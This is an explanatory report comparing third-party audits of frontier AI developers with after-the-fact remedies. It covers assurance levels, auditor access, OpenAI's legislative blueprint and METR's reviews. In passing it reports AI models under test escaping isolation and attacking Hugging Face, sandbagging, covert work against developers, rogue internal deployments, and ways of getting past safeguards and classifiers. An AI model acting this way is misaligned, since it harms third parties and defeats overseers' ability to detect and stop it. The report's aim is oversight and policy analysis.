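# Third-party audits of AI models compared with after-the-fact remedies

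## What an audit is, and what it means to act before or after harm

In a third-party audit of artificial intelligence (AI), an outside body examines a company's models and working methods, using information the public does not have, and reports whether the company's safety claims are true. Audits are one way to deal with the risks of the most capable AI models. Another is to respond after something has gone wrong: engineers shut the system off, victims and governments sue, insurers pay, and public money goes to people whom nobody else compensates. Older industries use both approaches. For example, laboratories test toasters before shops sell them, and manufacturers recall toasters that later prove to be a fire hazard. Governments and companies are still deciding how much to rely on each approach for AI.

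In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general sought an after-the-fact remedy in November by suing OpenAI over the attack (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). On 3 December, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

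### Frontier models and frontier developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models are commonly defined either by capability or by the computing power used to train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for auditing these models, counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators mostly use computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

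Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, but regulators can administer a threshold based on it more easily, and companies can predict whether they will cross it. The proxy also becomes less accurate over time. Brundage and colleagues point out that a threshold for "pre-training", the first and once dominant stage of training, misses later training by trial and reward and the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer, both of which now matter more than they did.

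A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. A firm that only builds a product on another company's model is not a frontier developer. SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The laws and proposals aimed at these companies mostly concern catastrophic risk. Under a draft federal bill by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Californian law also has exclusions, including information that people could find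 elsewhere in much the same form and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Much of what people already sue over is smaller in scale, and an audit confined to catastrophic risk might not cover any of it. For example, at least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

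### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between these terms, which writers on AI policy often use interchangeably. To see why, suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses 99 out of 100 requests for help breaking into a computer network.

An evaluation measures something about a model or the company that runs it. Here a tester would send the model a few thousand such requests, some of them disguised, and count the refusals. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. A verifier would go through the developer's records to see whether it ran the test it described, and on the same version of the model that it released. An audit is a systematic examination that compares its findings with a standard, and it may use both evaluation and verification. The auditor would also ask whether 99 in 100 is good enough under the company's own safety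 framework, who in the company saw the figure, and whether that person had the authority to delay the release. The confidence an audit justifies depends on its depth, which the same paper grades on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

Official usage is looser. The *Glossary of Terms* from the NTIA, a US agency for telecommunications and information policy, defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria, and a company can audit itself. So when a company promises "an audit", people can't tell from the word alone whether an outsider will take part, or whether that outsider will see more than the public does.

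### First, second and third parties

In a first-party check, the developer examines itself. For example, its staff might test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen and publish the result in the model's system card, the report that usually accompanies a release. A second-party check comes from a customer or business partner, such as a hospital chain that tests a model on its own cases before signing a contract. A third-party check comes from a body outside that relationship. *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), includes certification bodies, accreditation bodies and regulators in this last group.

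In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

A government body can be a second party, such as a defence ministry testing a model it means to buy, or a third party, such as a regulator or public testing institute. Brundage and colleagues count the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute as third parties. Both institutes have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

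The distinction between second and third parties is not always clear. The NTIA writes of "a contracted second party", and most evaluators who see a developer's non-public information do so under a contract with that developer, so either label could reasonably apply to them. Their freedom to report bad news matters more than the label.

### Before and after harm

A before-the-fact (*ex ante*) rule applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a duty to test binds even a developer whose model never hurts anyone. An after-the-fact (*ex post*) remedy takes effect only once harm has occurred, but the expectation of paying for harm gives a company a reason to take care beforehand. The economic theory of liability starts from that observation.

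A hypothetical example shows the order of the main instruments. In January, a developer finishes training a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

In February the developer's staff and a public institute *test* the model. In March an outside *audit* covers the test results as well as the company's security and decision-making. Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's November 2026 overview of American frontier AI rules. The *release decision* comes in April. For now the developer makes it; bills that would let the federal government suspend or shut down a dangerous system have not become law. The developer releases the model and begins *monitoring* it for signs of misuse. Developers keep changing their systems after release, so the March audit may already be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's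 conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

In June a criminal gang uses the model to break into the networks of two hundred hospitals. Operations stop, patients die, and the damage exceeds a billion dollars. The developer files an *incident report*. If the event counts as a "critical safety incident", California gives the developer 15 days from discovery to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *Containment* has to start sooner, so the developer cuts off the gang's accounts or withdraws the model, and the hospitals disconnect their machines. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the gang could have kept a copy and continued using it after the developer withdrew the model.

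Then the hospitals and the families sue for *damages*. If the developer cannot pay, or if nobody can prove that the harm would not have happened without its model, the only remedy left is *public compensation*, in which taxpayers cover some of the loss.

| Instrument | When it takes effect | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release | Information |
| Audit | Before release, then at intervals | Information |
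| Release decision | Before release | Restriction, if the answer is no |
| Monitoring | From release onwards | Information |
| Incident report | After harm starts | Information |
| Containment | After harm starts | Restriction |
| Damages | After harm | Money |
| Public compensation | After harm | Money |

A model can cause harm before it is released. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and OpenAI had yet to release one of them. An audit that waited for the release decision would have come too late. Rules written around release can therefore miss dangers that arise inside the company.

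Lawsuits are an after-the-fact remedy, but they can also restrict future conduct. California's attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and, as a penalty for past conduct, to give up any profits from the ones he calls risky, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Information and restriction

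Half of the instruments in the table, including the audit, only provide information. Even if the auditor in March had discovered how much the model helps with break-ins and reported it plainly, the report by itself would not have stopped the release in April. The company's board, a regulator, an insurer or a large customer would have had to act on it.

Financial auditing works the same way. An accountant can refuse to sign off a company's books, but any consequences come from the investors, lenders and regulators who read the refusal. For AI, Brundage and colleagues say that safety requires standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them, which audits supply. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without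 a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast quoted her in *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

Current arrangements attach quite different consequences to the information they produce. The White House accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so a bad audit has no legal consequence under the accord. SB 53 is a law, but a large part of its purpose is still to produce information. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes its logic: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies check the claims, and legislators use what they learn for later policy. Anthropic's draft bill goes further, though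 outside evaluators would still only provide information. They would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about an imminent risk of the listed kinds, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

An audit can be used in a lawsuit as well as in a release decision. A March report warning of break-ins would give the hospitals' lawyers strong evidence in June. A clean report might help the developer by suggesting that the company had followed good practice and that the blame lay elsewhere.

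### Measures that straddle the line

Resilience measures are preparations that help a society withstand harm and recover from it. In the imagined case, some of the two hundred hospitals had kept offline copies of their patient records and practised working on paper. They paid for these preparations long before June, but benefited from them only once the attack began. Sprinkler systems are similar, because builders install them before a fire but they don't prevent it from starting.

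People who favour resilience and people who favour audits both often speak of acting early, which causes confusion. An audit can lead someone to prevent the attack, while offline records make it less harmful. This report classifies resilience by when it takes effect, so it counts as an after-the-fact remedy even though somebody has to build it in advance. It is also a societal remedy, because hospitals, utilities and governments supply it rather than the developer. Insurance similarly involves action before and after harm, since the company buys it beforehand and the insurer pays afterwards.

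### Five views and three questions

Proposals for combining these instruments fall into five broad views.

1. Outside auditors should examine developers and publish what they find, and each developer should go on deciding for itself what to release.
2. Independent evaluators should test frontier models, and government should have the power to stop a release that is too dangerous.
3. Government should license private verification organizations and let them compete to check developers against a public standard.
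4. Developers should pay for the harm their models cause, and insurers should put a price on the risk in advance.
5. Society should expect some harm to get through and should spend on defences, emergency response and support for the people it hits.

Few governments hold only one of these views. California combines parts of the first, third and fourth. It has the disclosure law and a pending lawsuit against OpenAI. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes what its legislators added this year: a process for setting standards for independent verification organizations and a state register of AI auditors.

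The views differ mostly on three questions, and the first is whether auditors can detect the danger at all. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains notoriously hard to build a test that reliably measures what the tester wants to know. If auditors would usually have missed the problem in March, everything that depends on their report is weaker than it looks.

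Auditors also may not stay independent of the companies that give them access and often pay them. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

After-the-fact remedies can repair only some harms. Money can replace the hospitals' computers and lost income, but it cannot bring back the patients who died, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. The five views start from very different guesses about how much of the risk from frontier models comes from harms that can be repaired.

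## What a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer would involve

Most of the five views depend on an outsider examining a developer. Miles Brundage, who founded the research institute AVERI, and 47 co-authors give the fullest account of how that would work. In what they call frontier AI auditing, an auditor verifies a developer's claims and evaluates the developer against a standard. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. When Brundage and his colleagues published the proposal in January 2026, they wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out audits or rely on them, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the work first-hand, and their employers would gain if there were more of it.

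The proposal has eight design principles:

1. Audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
2. Auditors examine the company as a whole as well as its individual models.
3. Every audit states how much confidence it justifies.
4. Auditors get access deep enough to convince outsiders and secure enough to reassure the company.
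5. Checking continues after the first report, and findings lapse when the facts behind them change.
6. Auditors are experts and have no financial or political reason to favour a result.
7. Auditors follow a standard process that others could repeat, but they choose their own tests.
8. Reports have a common structure that outsiders can understand.

### Setting the scope and the standard

An audit starts with a contract that sets out what the auditor will examine and what each side must do. Brundage and colleagues checked whether their four kinds of risk were broad enough by reviewing the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The only incidents outside these four involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little damage, such as invented citations in a textbook. They deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people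 losing skills they have handed over to AI.

This scope is wider than that of American law. According to the paper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover social harms. An auditor who checked only for compliance with SB 53 would have no reason to ask whether the company's chatbot encourages self-harm.

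The auditor also needs a standard to compare the company with. Brundage and colleagues propose three sources: the company's own safety policies, the law, and industry best practice. Best practice matters because a company can easily keep its promises if it promises very little. An auditor could confirm a developer's claim that it thought about safety before a release, for example, and learn almost nothing. But no criteria for frontier AI are yet both widely accepted and detailed enough to audit against, and existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy without specifying what the policy must achieve. Early auditors would therefore often have to measure each company against its own promises.

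A badly drawn scope can also make an accurate report misleading. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

- The auditor examines the public chatbot, while staff inside the company use a more capable version with fewer restrictions.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the tests. The model is the same, but the system around it is not.
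- Each part is safe but the combination isn't. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still carry it out in small steps when other software directs it.
- The company protects its public product well and its model weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

To avoid these mistakes, the lead auditor would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and the way it makes decisions.

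### Choosing a level of assurance

How thoroughly the auditor investigates depends on how much confidence people need in the result, and each of the four AI Assurance Levels can miss different problems.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can detect | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment |
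| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; test results that the company picked because they looked good | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every system, including weights and training data, and any decision or member of staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
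| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly believes what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and could say that she had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release rule. Auditors at either level can find mistakes but will probably miss fraud.

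The authors recommend AAL-1 now as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though they warn that these figures are very uncertain. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January they expected AAL-2 to become workable by mid-2026. They guessed that AAL-3 would be workable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

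AAL-4 is still an aim because the auditor would have to show that nothing important is missing. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature in seconds. To rule out such acts, an auditor would need unforgeable records of what the company's chips have been doing. Researchers are working on "proof of training", evidence that a company produced a model the way it claims, and on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. These methods still need too much computing power to use at scale.

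The information that would convince a sceptic is often what a company most needs to keep secret. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty, and Brundage and colleagues have arms control in mind. They think the United States and China might one day need AAL-4 audits to confirm that both are keeping an agreement on AI safety. For an ordinary purchase of AI software, an AAL-4 audit would cost far more than it was worth.

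### Agreeing access

Once the parties have chosen a level, they have to agree on what the auditor may see. Each additional kind of access lets the auditor answer questions that they couldn't answer with the previous kinds.

*Query access* lets auditors send requests to a model and read its replies. One harmful reply proves that the model can produce it, but even a thousand harmless replies are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a cleverer request might have succeeded. Auditors learn more if they can switch off the safety filters or use a "helpful-only" version, which has few or no trained refusals. They can then tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or has it but refuses to provide it.

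*Internal documents* show how the developer reached its conclusions. Suppose a developer ran a test five times and published the best result. An outsider with query access could repeat the test and get a worse score without knowing why, but with the logs she could see all five runs. Documents also reveal earlier incidents and the threat the developer had in mind when it designed its safeguards.

*Staff interviews* show whether people follow the documents. For example, a release checklist may have every required signature, but an engineer may tell the auditors that managers usually sign it after the launch.

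*Model internals* are a model's weights and the patterns of activity inside it as it runs. They help an auditor investigate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that is hiding an ability can look the same as one that lacks it if the auditor sees only its replies. An auditor who can also train the model can check whether a little extra training brings out an ability it did not show before.

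*Training records* include the training data and logs of each training run and of how the company used its computing power. The auditor can use them to find out whether the model was trained on the test questions and to look for models the company didn't disclose. If the records account for only 70% of the computing power the company used, she has to ask what the other 30% was for.

Writers on auditing often distinguish "black-box" access, where an auditor sees only a model's replies, from "grey-box" and "white-box" access, where the auditor sees part or all of its workings. These categories are loose. For example, Brundage and colleagues list a model's chain of thought (its written working before an answer) as grey-box information, but they would show it to an auditor at AAL-1, where access is otherwise mostly black-box.

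Giving auditors access to a model creates risks, since a thief could steal its weights from a careless auditor. Companies planning a merger already manage a similar risk by letting a small, separate team read sensitive files in a "clean room", and AI auditors could work on company premises or on secured laptops. The auditor's test questions need protection too, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try a system that hides each side's material from the other, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use.

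A company may still refuse to show an auditor something. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. In January 2026, evaluators could not insist on greater access. Most had only the interface that ordinary customers use, and those who saw a model before release rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch. Some found that the developer had updated the model midway through their tests.

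### Testing the model and its safeguards

The auditor then chooses her tests and, ideally, writes down the pass marks before seeing any results, so that she can't adjust them afterwards. Brundage and colleagues insist that she should choose the methods herself. An auditor who only repeats the company's tests will repeat any mistakes in their design.

To test a safeguard, an auditor has to attack it. Some attackers divide a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. To find out whether the company would notice, the auditor needs ordinary accounts, because the company might treat them differently if it knew they were hers. Such tests usually break the company's terms of use, so one proposal is for developers and legislators to create a safe harbour for researchers who do them in good faith.

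The auditor must also confirm that the system she tested is the one the public uses. Researchers are developing "fingerprints" that detect a change in a model from its replies, but they don't yet know how reliably these would reveal a change to a filter or to the standing instructions a company gives its model. Even if a test is well designed, the model may be capable of worse behaviour than the auditor finds.

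### Examining the organisation

A developer's most capable model may be unreleased, so the auditor asks which models staff use, what those models have permission to do, and who watches them. Computing records also help, because a large internal project uses a lot of computing power even if it is unannounced.

For information security, auditors can draw on penetration testers, whom companies already pay to break into their own networks and who do much of this work. Brundage and colleagues, who report that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers, want the lead auditor to see the testers' findings even when the company hires the testers separately. Otherwise, the auditor and the testers might each assume that the other had checked how the company protects its model weights.

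Safety decisions are harder to examine. The auditor would pick a past release and check the records for the test results, the warnings staff raised, who approved the launch and what that person knew at the time. The auditor would then interview the people involved. The authors proposed this review but, as of January 2026, knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

Few organisations could do all of this alone. A lead auditor would bring in specialists, for example in biology or network security, and take responsibility for the whole audit. Who should pay the lead auditor is a separate problem, and the authors want alternatives to payment by the audited company.

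### Reporting, following up and letting findings expire

Before the report is final, the company can correct factual errors and add evidence. The auditor records any objections but decides the conclusions. The report gives the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, and lists anything the company refused to show. The board and senior executives receive the full report, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public might get only a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

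The auditor also recommends repairs, and the company may make them before anything becomes public. This is good for safety but makes published reports harder to interpret. A favourable report could describe a company that was careful from the start or one that fixed a serious problem the week before, and readers could tell which only if the report listed the repairs.

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to name the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version and set of filters. If one of these changes in a way that matters, the finding is suspended or downgraded until someone rechecks it. How often auditors check each part of the system depends on how fast it changes. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, look again after each new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. An embedded evaluator,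 who works inside the company with continuing access, might notice a change sooner.

Auditors would have difficulty deciding which changes to an AI system matter. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how large an error must be before it counts, but AI auditing has no agreed equivalent. Developers update their systems constantly, and a small change to a filter can matter more than a large change elsewhere.

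### An imaginary audit of a biological safeguard

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that its safeguards prevent people from using its new model to make a biological weapon. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests for help making one, and a classifier (a second, smaller model) scans every conversation and blocks the dangerous ones.

At AAL-1, a small team that includes a biologist spends four weeks on the claim. The team first switches off the classifier and asks the model its own unpublished questions to measure the model's dangerous knowledge. The model answers many of them correctly, so the safeguards matter. The team then switches the classifier back on and tries to get past it with disguised requests, unusual chemical notation and long conversations that approach the subject slowly. A few attempts work, and the company repairs the gaps. The auditors also read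 an outline of the safeguards, interview the head of safety, and receive a signed statement that every customer's version of the model uses the classifier. They report that in four weeks they found no reliable way past the repaired safeguards on the version they tested.

At AAL-2, the audit takes six months, and the team no longer accepts the signed statement. It checks the developer's deployment records and finds that a drug company has a version without the classifier for legitimate research, and that several hundred people there can log in to it. The team repeats a sample of the developer's tests and finds that those tests used only single questions, although the classifier is weakest in long conversations. The decision records show that the safety framework required the classifier to catch 99% of dangerous requests, but it caught 97% in the last test before launch and a manager approved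 an exception. Two employees say in interviews that they objected. The auditors also study the model's internals for signs that it withheld information when they questioned it.

The AAL-1 report would have been accurate, but it would have covered only one version of the model, and not the one most likely to cause trouble. The AAL-2 team could still miss a second model that the developer had secretly trained without safeguards, because the records the team sampled might contain no trace of it.

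### What developers describe

The industry's own account of outside checking is much narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three purposes for which the forum's members, who are frontier developers, use outside assessors. For *confirmation*, assessors check the developer's own work, for example by asking whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. To test *robustness*, they apply their own methods or attack the safeguards. For *supplementation*, they provide skills the developer lacks.

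These tasks overlap with the testing stage of an audit, but the developer decides when to call in assessors and how deeply they investigate. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, and wants training data and model weights protected. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to both at the higher levels. The forum's account excludes broader auditing and checks on whether a company obeys the law. It includes "holistic reviews", in which outsiders judge whether the evidence supports the developer's reasoning about a release. However, these reviewers work from the developer's documents, which may not match what happens in practice. The forum even allows sufficiently independent staff of the developer to do some open-ended assessments, whereas Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal auditors independent enough.

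The forum has reasons for caution, since every extra person with access to the weights could leak them, and few organisations can do this work both rigorously and securely. It also presents the document as a description of current practice, not a standard. But anyone who relies on such an assessment learns only about the questions the developer chose to ask. In the imaginary case, the assessment might have been enough to test the classifier, but it would have covered the drug company's version only if the developer had raised it.

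### What outside reviewers have done

Reviews so far have been near the bottom of the scale. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe, and it showed METR both the full and redacted versions of its argument.

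In February 2026 Anthropic published a report with a section on whether its models could automate research and development. If an AI system could do the work of AI researchers, progress might become too fast for anyone to control. Anthropic concluded that the risk of this kind of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how METR, as an outside reviewer, checked that conclusion between 6 March and 27 April.

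Anthropic's models did so well on most of its autonomy tests that the scores were no longer very informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The public report only summarized the survey, but METR saw the questions, as well as an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's tracking of how fast its own research was moving. METR could also use material Anthropic had shared for an earlier review of a different risk report, including five passages that the public could not read.

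The survey was weak evidence. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic contacted the five employees who first gave a different answer to discuss it, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026), in its summary of the original review, objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

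METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. A reader of the public report could not have discovered most of these problems, because they were in the survey's wording and in the conversations that followed it.

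The review also had limits. METR received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, and it did not judge whether the company was right to keep its other evidence from the public. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but it could have vetoed publication. The conclusion applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and when METR published the review in May, it added that the conclusion did not extend to a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

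METR obtained better terms for a second project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, four months after the period METR assessed.

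This project came closer to the whole-company audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, because METR assessed how each developer used its models internally and did not wait for a release. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn beforehand without the public knowing, and each could remove its own confidential information. METR mentioned these removals only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot check what it left out.

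Developers still mostly decide whether an outside review happens. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. The blogger Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so.

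## First view: audit and publish, and let the developer decide on release

Supporters of the first view would make outside reviews mandatory but still let developers decide what to release. The most detailed proposal of this kind is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law. California, New York and Illinois have already passed similar laws.

In the earlier example of a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, a public institute would test the model and might advise the developer to offer it only to customers with verified identities. The developer could ignore the advice and release the model to everyone in April. But it would have to publish the institute's findings along with its response, and customers, investors and legislators could then react.

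### The case for informing without blocking

Legislators know little about how dangerous frontier models are, and what they do know soon goes out of date. Singer and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which regulating early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A duty to disclose lets a government act early with little burden on companies. If the duty proves pointless, companies will have wasted some time on paperwork, but if it proves useful, legislators will have several years of evidence when they consider stricter rules.

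Uncertain evidence is also easier to report than to rule on. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claim about automated research, it could accept the conclusion and still criticise the evidence. An official with a veto would have had to say yes or no, and a plain yes would have hidden the weaknesses.

Detailed technical rules are likely to become outdated. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and let independent people test them may last longer than a rule specifying how to build a model. Auditors can change their methods each year without waiting for a legislature to change the law.

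Another argument is that an official who has the power to stop a dangerous release can also stop one for bad reasons, for example because the model criticises the government. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) finds many faults in OpenAI's proposal but accepts that it is legitimate to want no single government censor between a company and its customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes a related point from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI. Ball wanted a civilian agency to do the testing, mostly without classified methods, because secret testing could turn into a licensing system that nobody had voted for.

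An audit report can have a large effect even if the auditor has no power to block a release. Mowshowitz expects that if a test gave an alarming enough result, national security officials would step in whether or not a law authorised them to, and the major developers would cooperate. This supports the first view, since it suggests that information would be enough in an emergency. But it also means the government would have a veto in practice, with no rules about when to use it and no clear way for a developer to appeal.

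Khan thinks that publicity, backed by liability for severe harm, would work well enough for most of what OpenAI proposes. The case for this view is weakest for the worst risks, because publicity and liability cannot be relied on to prevent a catastrophe and could not undo one.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026. It proposes three kinds of outside check, which differ in who does the work and when.

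- **An annual audit.** Each large frontier developer would hire an independent auditor to check whether it obeys the law, follows its own safety framework, and has working internal controls. Common standards would let one audit serve several jurisdictions.
- **An evaluation before release.** CAISI would test the most capable models before the public could use them. It would examine what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release.
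- **Periodic technical assessments.** Organisations certified by CAISI would examine developers above a certain level of capability whether or not a release was coming. They would look at security, at powerful models that only staff use, and at progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

The pre-release evaluation would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would then have a legal deadline for each evaluation. If it missed the deadline because of a shortage of staff or hardware, or "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. A developer that updated its model often would need a new evaluation only when a change passed a set threshold.

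OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors", so a developer would remain liable for severe harm and would not gain general protection from lawsuits by passing an audit. Khan calls this a stance and not yet a standard, because OpenAI does not specify how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or whether a clean audit would count as evidence of care.

In return for these duties, OpenAI wants federal law to preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks. States could still make rules on other subjects, such as child protection, electricity and AI education.

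The blueprint's one real restriction is that federal agencies could not use a frontier system that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that avoided testing could still sell to the public, but not to the federal government. OpenAI also wants public spending on defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, which it had discussed in a separate paper in April.

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. OpenAI's periodic assessments would help, since they cover internal use and monitoring. But the blueprint's duty to report serious incidents covers "deployed models", so OpenAI might not have had to report the attack, which involved models still being tested.

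Developers would publish reports on their models but could remove trade secrets and anything that might harm security. Khan points out that the annual audit would check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its removals were justified. She suggests that the company also file an unedited version with a regulator in confidence.

### The deadline, the definitions and preemption

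Khan's most serious objection is that if several developers finished models in the same month, CAISI might not have time to test them all before the deadline, and the untested ones could go on sale. A draft House bill from June implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the main difficulty at that level would be paying for experts, whom AI companies also want to hire.

The best reply is that without a deadline, a slow agency could block a release by never finishing its work. Officials would then have the veto this view is meant to deny them, without having to explain their decision. Mowshowitz finds it hard to object to compulsory tests if they have a time limit and do not themselves block a release.

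As a compromise, Khan proposes that a missed deadline lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission. This seems better than either extreme, because CAISI would get more time during a rush but could not delay a model forever. Congress could also start the clock only once the developer had given CAISI everything it needed. Otherwise, a company could benefit from handing over its model late.

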